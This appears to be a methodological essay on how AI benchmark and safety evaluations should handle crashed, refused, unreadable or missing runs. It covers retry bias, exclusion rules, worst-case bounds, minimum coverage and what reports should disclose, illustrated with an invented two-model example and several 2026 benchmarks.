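| Rerun the crashed requests | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 11.1% |

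Correcting the item numbers takes two lines:

```python
number = replies["item"].str.removeprefix("item-")
replies["item"] = "item-" + number.str.zfill(4)     # "item-412" -> "item-0412"
```

The two easiest repairs recover 60 runs and leave B ahead. If the researcher stopped there, she would have data from more runs and more confidence in a wrong ranking. She should therefore decide which repairs to make before she sees how they affect the scores, and apply each one to both models.

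Stored replies make many repairs possible without running a model again. *AusClinBench* found that one of its answer keys, on preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, came from an outdated review and had marked 19 of 28 models wrong for giving the current answer. In the half of the test where the models saw only the question, correcting the key and rescoring the stored replies fixed the problem. In the other half, the prompt had included the outdated rule, so those 28 replies have no score until someone reruns the models with a corrected prompt.

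Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried both re-parsing and asking again in *SCOPEBENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether models know which social norms apply everywhere and which belong to one culture. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a total of 74 unreadable responses. The researchers resent each of those prompts once, and every new response was also unreadable.

Re-parsing stored text worked much better for Claude Haiku 4.5, recovering 1,632 of 2,241 unreadable results. In 1,166 of these, the unreadable text came from the grader, GPT‑5.5, which had answered with a single word, as instructed, but the parser was written for a longer response. Most of the remaining unreadable results were refusals by Haiku that contained no answer to extract.

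In the invented evaluation, a wider pattern would match "Verdict: partly harmful", but the researcher would still have to decide whether that counts as harmful. It wouldn't help when the grader ran out of space or declined to judge. A second grader should judge those replies, along with a sample of those the first grader could judge, so that the researcher can see whether one is stricter. When Liang and colleagues had two other models regrade 500 responses from each evaluated model, the harmful-response rates moved by up to 5.8 points. The ranking of the models barely changed, but 5.8 points is nearly three times the gap between A and B in the published report.

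Some lost runs can be recovered only for a short time. When an Inspect evaluation crashes, some finished runs may not have reached the log yet. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect keeps these runs in a separate database for three days after the process ends. A researcher who discovers the loss a month later will have to rerun them, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

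### How reruns can bias a score

Rerunning only the failed runs can bias a score even if every rerun finishes, because it allows extra chances to succeed, which the UK AI Security Institute warns about.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks, and half of its unsuccessful attempts end in a crash. It solves about 30 tasks and crashes on about 35. If the researcher reruns the crashed attempts once, the agent solves another 10 or 11, and its measured success rate rises to about 40% even though its ability hasn't changed.

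On a harmful-response test, reruns can instead leave an existing bias in place. Suppose each of 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of getting a harmful reply. Half of the harmful replies time out because they are long, and so do 5% of the harmless ones. The first attempt produces 50 harmful replies among 905, or 5.5%. If the researcher reruns the other 95 requests until they all finish, she gets about five more harmful replies, for a total of 55 in 1,000. Coverage rises from 90.5% to 100%, but the measured rate is still 5.5% because the time limit also removes half of the harmful replies from each round of reruns.

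Inspect records the errors that led to each retry, so a researcher can follow the institute's advice to compare retried runs with the rest. This would reveal a problem in the hacking example, where the agent solved 30% of the tasks it retried and 46% of the others. It would not reveal the bias in the harmful-response example, where both groups have a rate of 5.5%. A longer time limit would fix that bias, but the researcher should rerun both models on all requests under the new limit, including those that finished the first time.

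*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can generate random values from a requested distribution, retries invalid outputs up to five times and claims that this doesn't bias its measures. That is true only if the measures are meant to describe only valid outputs. Values outside the permitted range count as invalid, so if a model asked for numbers from 1 to 10 often produces 11, discarding the 11s makes it look better at the task. The benchmark publishes its retry rates, which makes the problem visible. On one group of tasks, Llama‑3.2‑1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT‑5.4 on none.

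Retrying only failures that can't depend on the model's reply avoids most of this bias. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study comparing languages, allows one replacement if a technical failure was demonstrably unrelated to the conditions under comparison and happened before any check of the request's content. Both attempts stay on record. Timeouts, crashes, rejections based on content and runs that a person cancelled all count as outcomes.

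*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, is more lenient and repeats calls that ended in timeouts, server errors or missing responses. These included four calls that the provider of Sarvam‑105B had rejected without producing any text. This is reasonable for physics tasks. In a test of harmful requests, however, such a rejection could come from the provider's safety filter, and repeating the call until it succeeded would remove a refusal from the results.

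### Scoring every lost run as wrong

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese healthcare licensing exams and scored refusals, unreadable answers, infrastructure errors and missing results as wrong. This gives every model the same denominator and prevents a model from raising its accuracy by declining hard questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40, leaving out the refusals would give it a score of 100%. The rule also prevents the analyst from deciding case by case which failures to exclude.

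The argument about declining doesn't apply to infrastructure errors, because the model doesn't cause them. If two models would each answer 80% of the questions correctly, but one provider drops a random 5% of requests, counting the dropped requests as wrong gives scores of 80% and 76%.

Scoring refusals as wrong can also distort a comparison between conditions. On 185 of the exam questions, the answer options were pictures. When Xun and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT‑5 mini scored 8.1%, below the roughly 20.4% expected from random guessing, because it often declined to answer. Declining was sensible, but it made the pictures appear to help more than they would have if the model had guessed. Xun and colleagues therefore examined these refusals separately by asking the model to guess.

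*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) treats failed outputs and missing records differently. It gives a model 16 attempts at each coding task, scores empty or malformed outputs as zero, and keeps them in the denominator. But if a record is missing or duplicated, the result can't be released. Without that check, a script that lost half its records and filled them in as zeros would make a good model look bad, and nobody would know the script was at fault.

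### Leaving out failures that weren't the model's

Inspect leaves out unreadable verdicts by default, so that a grader's failure doesn't count against the evaluated model. An evaluation module for the website software Drupal has switched to the same rule, according to its *Troubleshooting* guide. The module used to turn a grader's non-numeric score into 0, the worst possible, but now it records an error and leaves the question out.

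This rule assumes that the remaining runs are typical, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) shows how that assumption can fail. The paper tested whether language models can improve the software that surrounds them when they play the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI agents. Technical problems affected 44 results. Excluding the seven series of revisions whose final comparison was affected gives an average gain of 1.02 points on new games. But all seven had originally shown improvement, so excluding them removed some of the evidence for it, and the paper notes that the results are not missing at random.

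### Reporting bounds

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* also lets each affected score take any value from 0 to 100, which puts the gain between −0.21 and 6.46 points. This range includes zero, so there may have been no gain, but it rules out a large loss.

Bounds reflect only what the data support. Their main drawback is that they may not answer the question. Before any repairs, they can't rank models A and B, even though somebody may have to choose between them.

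Recovering lost runs can make the bounds much more useful. Suppose the researcher makes every repair except rerunning the crashed requests. She then has 81 harmful responses for A with 5 runs missing, and 95 for B with 40 missing. The bounds are 8.1–8.6% for A and 9.5–13.5% for B. They no longer overlap, so A is safer on these requests regardless of how the crashed runs would have turned out. She can report that ranking without rerunning the crashed requests, which might introduce bias.

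### What "wrong" means on a safety test

The same rule can have opposite effects on two safety tests. The table shows each rule applied to the invented evaluation before any repairs, and to the earlier agent that crashed on 20 of its 100 hacking tasks.

| Treatment of lost runs | A: harmful responses | B: harmful responses | Agent: tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count them as harmful or solved | 9.8% | 20.1% | 50.0% |
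| Count them as harmless or failed | 7.8% | 5.1% | 30.0% |
| Leave them out | 8.0% | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Report bounds | 7.8–9.8% | 5.1–20.1% | 30.0–50.0% |

Scoring lost runs as wrong makes B look as dangerous as possible on the harmful-request test, where a wrong response is a harmful one, but it makes the agent look as harmless as possible on the hacking test, where a wrong answer is a failed attack. A script that writes 0 for every lost run would make both look safer, because 0 means a failed attack on the hacking test and usually means "not harmful" on the other. Reports and code should therefore use words such as "harmful" and "failed" instead of "wrong".

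Liang and colleagues kept unreadable responses in the denominator but never counted them as errors, which also favours the model. Refusals had a similar effect on their main safety measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined the task, saying it was built for software development, and the grader classed about a fifth of its responses as evasive. Its harmful-response rate of 25.4% was the lowest of the 21 models. Without the evasive responses, the rate would be about 31.7%, higher than o3‑mini's 29.0%. Liang and colleagues left Haiku out of their comparison and recommended reporting separately how often a model does the task.

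How to treat a lost run depends on why it was lost. A refusal by the evaluated model, or a crash it caused, is part of its behavior and should count as an outcome. A request that never reached the model can be sent again or left out. When a verdict is unreadable or a crash has no known cause, the failure may depend on what the model wrote, so it is safest to report the lowest and highest results the lost runs could have produced.

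### What the report should state

A reader needs four things to check how a score treats lost runs:

- the number of planned and scored runs for each model and condition
- the number of excluded or repeated runs, by reason
- the rule for lost runs, and when the team chose it
- the score under at least one other rule

For model B, with every repair made except the reruns, this takes only a few lines:

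```text
Model B: 1,000 planned runs, 960 scored, 40 lost to crashes.
Harmful-response rate: 9.9% of scored runs.
If all 40 lost runs were harmless: 9.5%. If all were harmful: 13.5%.
We decided to leave out crashes before we graded any replies.
```

*AusClinBench* comes close to this standard. It gives a reason for each of its 38 results without a score:

| Reason | Results without a score |
|---|---:|
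| The prompt contained an outdated rule | 28 |
| The reply was unparseable | 6 |
| The request timed out | 3 |
| The provider's rate limit blocked the request | 1 |

It left the unparseable replies out of the scores but didn't ask the models again, because it regards those replies as real model behaviour. Counting the unparseable replies to questions without the rule as wrong lowers Claude Fable 5's score by the 1.2 points mentioned earlier and removes Claude Sonnet 5.5's small lead over GPT‑5.6 Luna. The exclusions therefore matter only for very close comparisons.

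The date of the rule matters because a team that has seen the scores can choose the rule whose result it likes best. In the invented evaluation, leaving out the lost runs puts B ahead, and counting them as harmful puts A ahead. Readers should know about a late change, even though it isn't necessarily dishonest. *AusClinBench* discloses that its pass mark was raised from 90% to 95% after earlier results were known, and shows that the verdict on the leading model is "undecided" at either mark.

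*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) suggests publishing the fixed list of test items and a small table of failure types with each headline score. The list lets other people work out how many runs were planned.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who leave a trial. The CONSORT statement, a widely used guideline for reporting randomized trials, calls for a flow diagram showing how many people in each group were assigned to it, how many received the treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many were included in the analysis. A row-count table gives the same kind of information about runs.

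Many trials also use intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop the treatment. If 20 of 100 patients stop taking a drug because it makes them ill, analyzing only the other 80 could make the drug look better than it is. Similarly, leaving out runs in which an agent crashed its own machine could make the agent look more capable. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* follows much the same logic and counts nearly everything that happens after a request gets through as an outcome.

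The comparison with clinical trials is limited because doctors can often still examine a patient who has stopped taking a drug, while a crashed run may have no outcome to examine. Intention-to-treat analysis supports keeping the run in the denominator, but it doesn't determine whether to count it as harmful. Evaluations also need explicit rules about retries, because an evaluator can rerun a request in seconds, while researchers can't restart a trial with the same patient.

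### When coverage is too low for a score

When too many runs are missing, a single percentage is more misleading than useful. *AusClinBench* gave no score to Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty, and any score would have covered only a biased subset of questions. *HEPToolBench 1.2* reports a model only when it has valid records for all 31 tasks. In Drupal's module, a model fails the quality check if fewer than half of the questions could be scored, however good the average is. This prevents a model from passing on a few questions that happened to score well when the grader temporarily fails.

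Half is enough to catch an outage but far too low for comparing models. Suppose two models have the same coverage c, and their reported rates differ by d. Their worst-case bounds don't overlap only if:

```
c > 1 / (1 + d)
```

| Difference between the reported rates | Coverage each model needs |
|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 98.0% |
| 5 points | 95.2% |
| 10 points | 90.9% |
| 20 points | 83.3% |

At 50% coverage, no difference would be large enough. The two-point gap between A and B requires about 98% coverage. A falls just short of that, and B falls far short. These figures ignore sampling error, so a comparison meant to apply beyond the test's own requests needs more coverage.

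The formula is stricter than necessary when the cause of the loss is clearly random. Half of a shuffled file, for example, still gives an unbiased rate. A fixed minimum can also be too strict if it covers results that the conclusion doesn't use. The code for *AusClinBench*'s pass mark gives no verdict if any result in the study is missing. But the verdict depends only on the leading model's answers without the rule, and all of those had scores, so *AusClinBench* applied the pass mark by hand.

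A team should set the minimum coverage for each model and condition before the evaluation. If a model falls below it, the team should still publish that model's counts and bounds. Otherwise a developer could avoid an unwelcome result by letting enough runs fail. For the same reason, if a model must pass a safety test before release, too little coverage should count as not passing.
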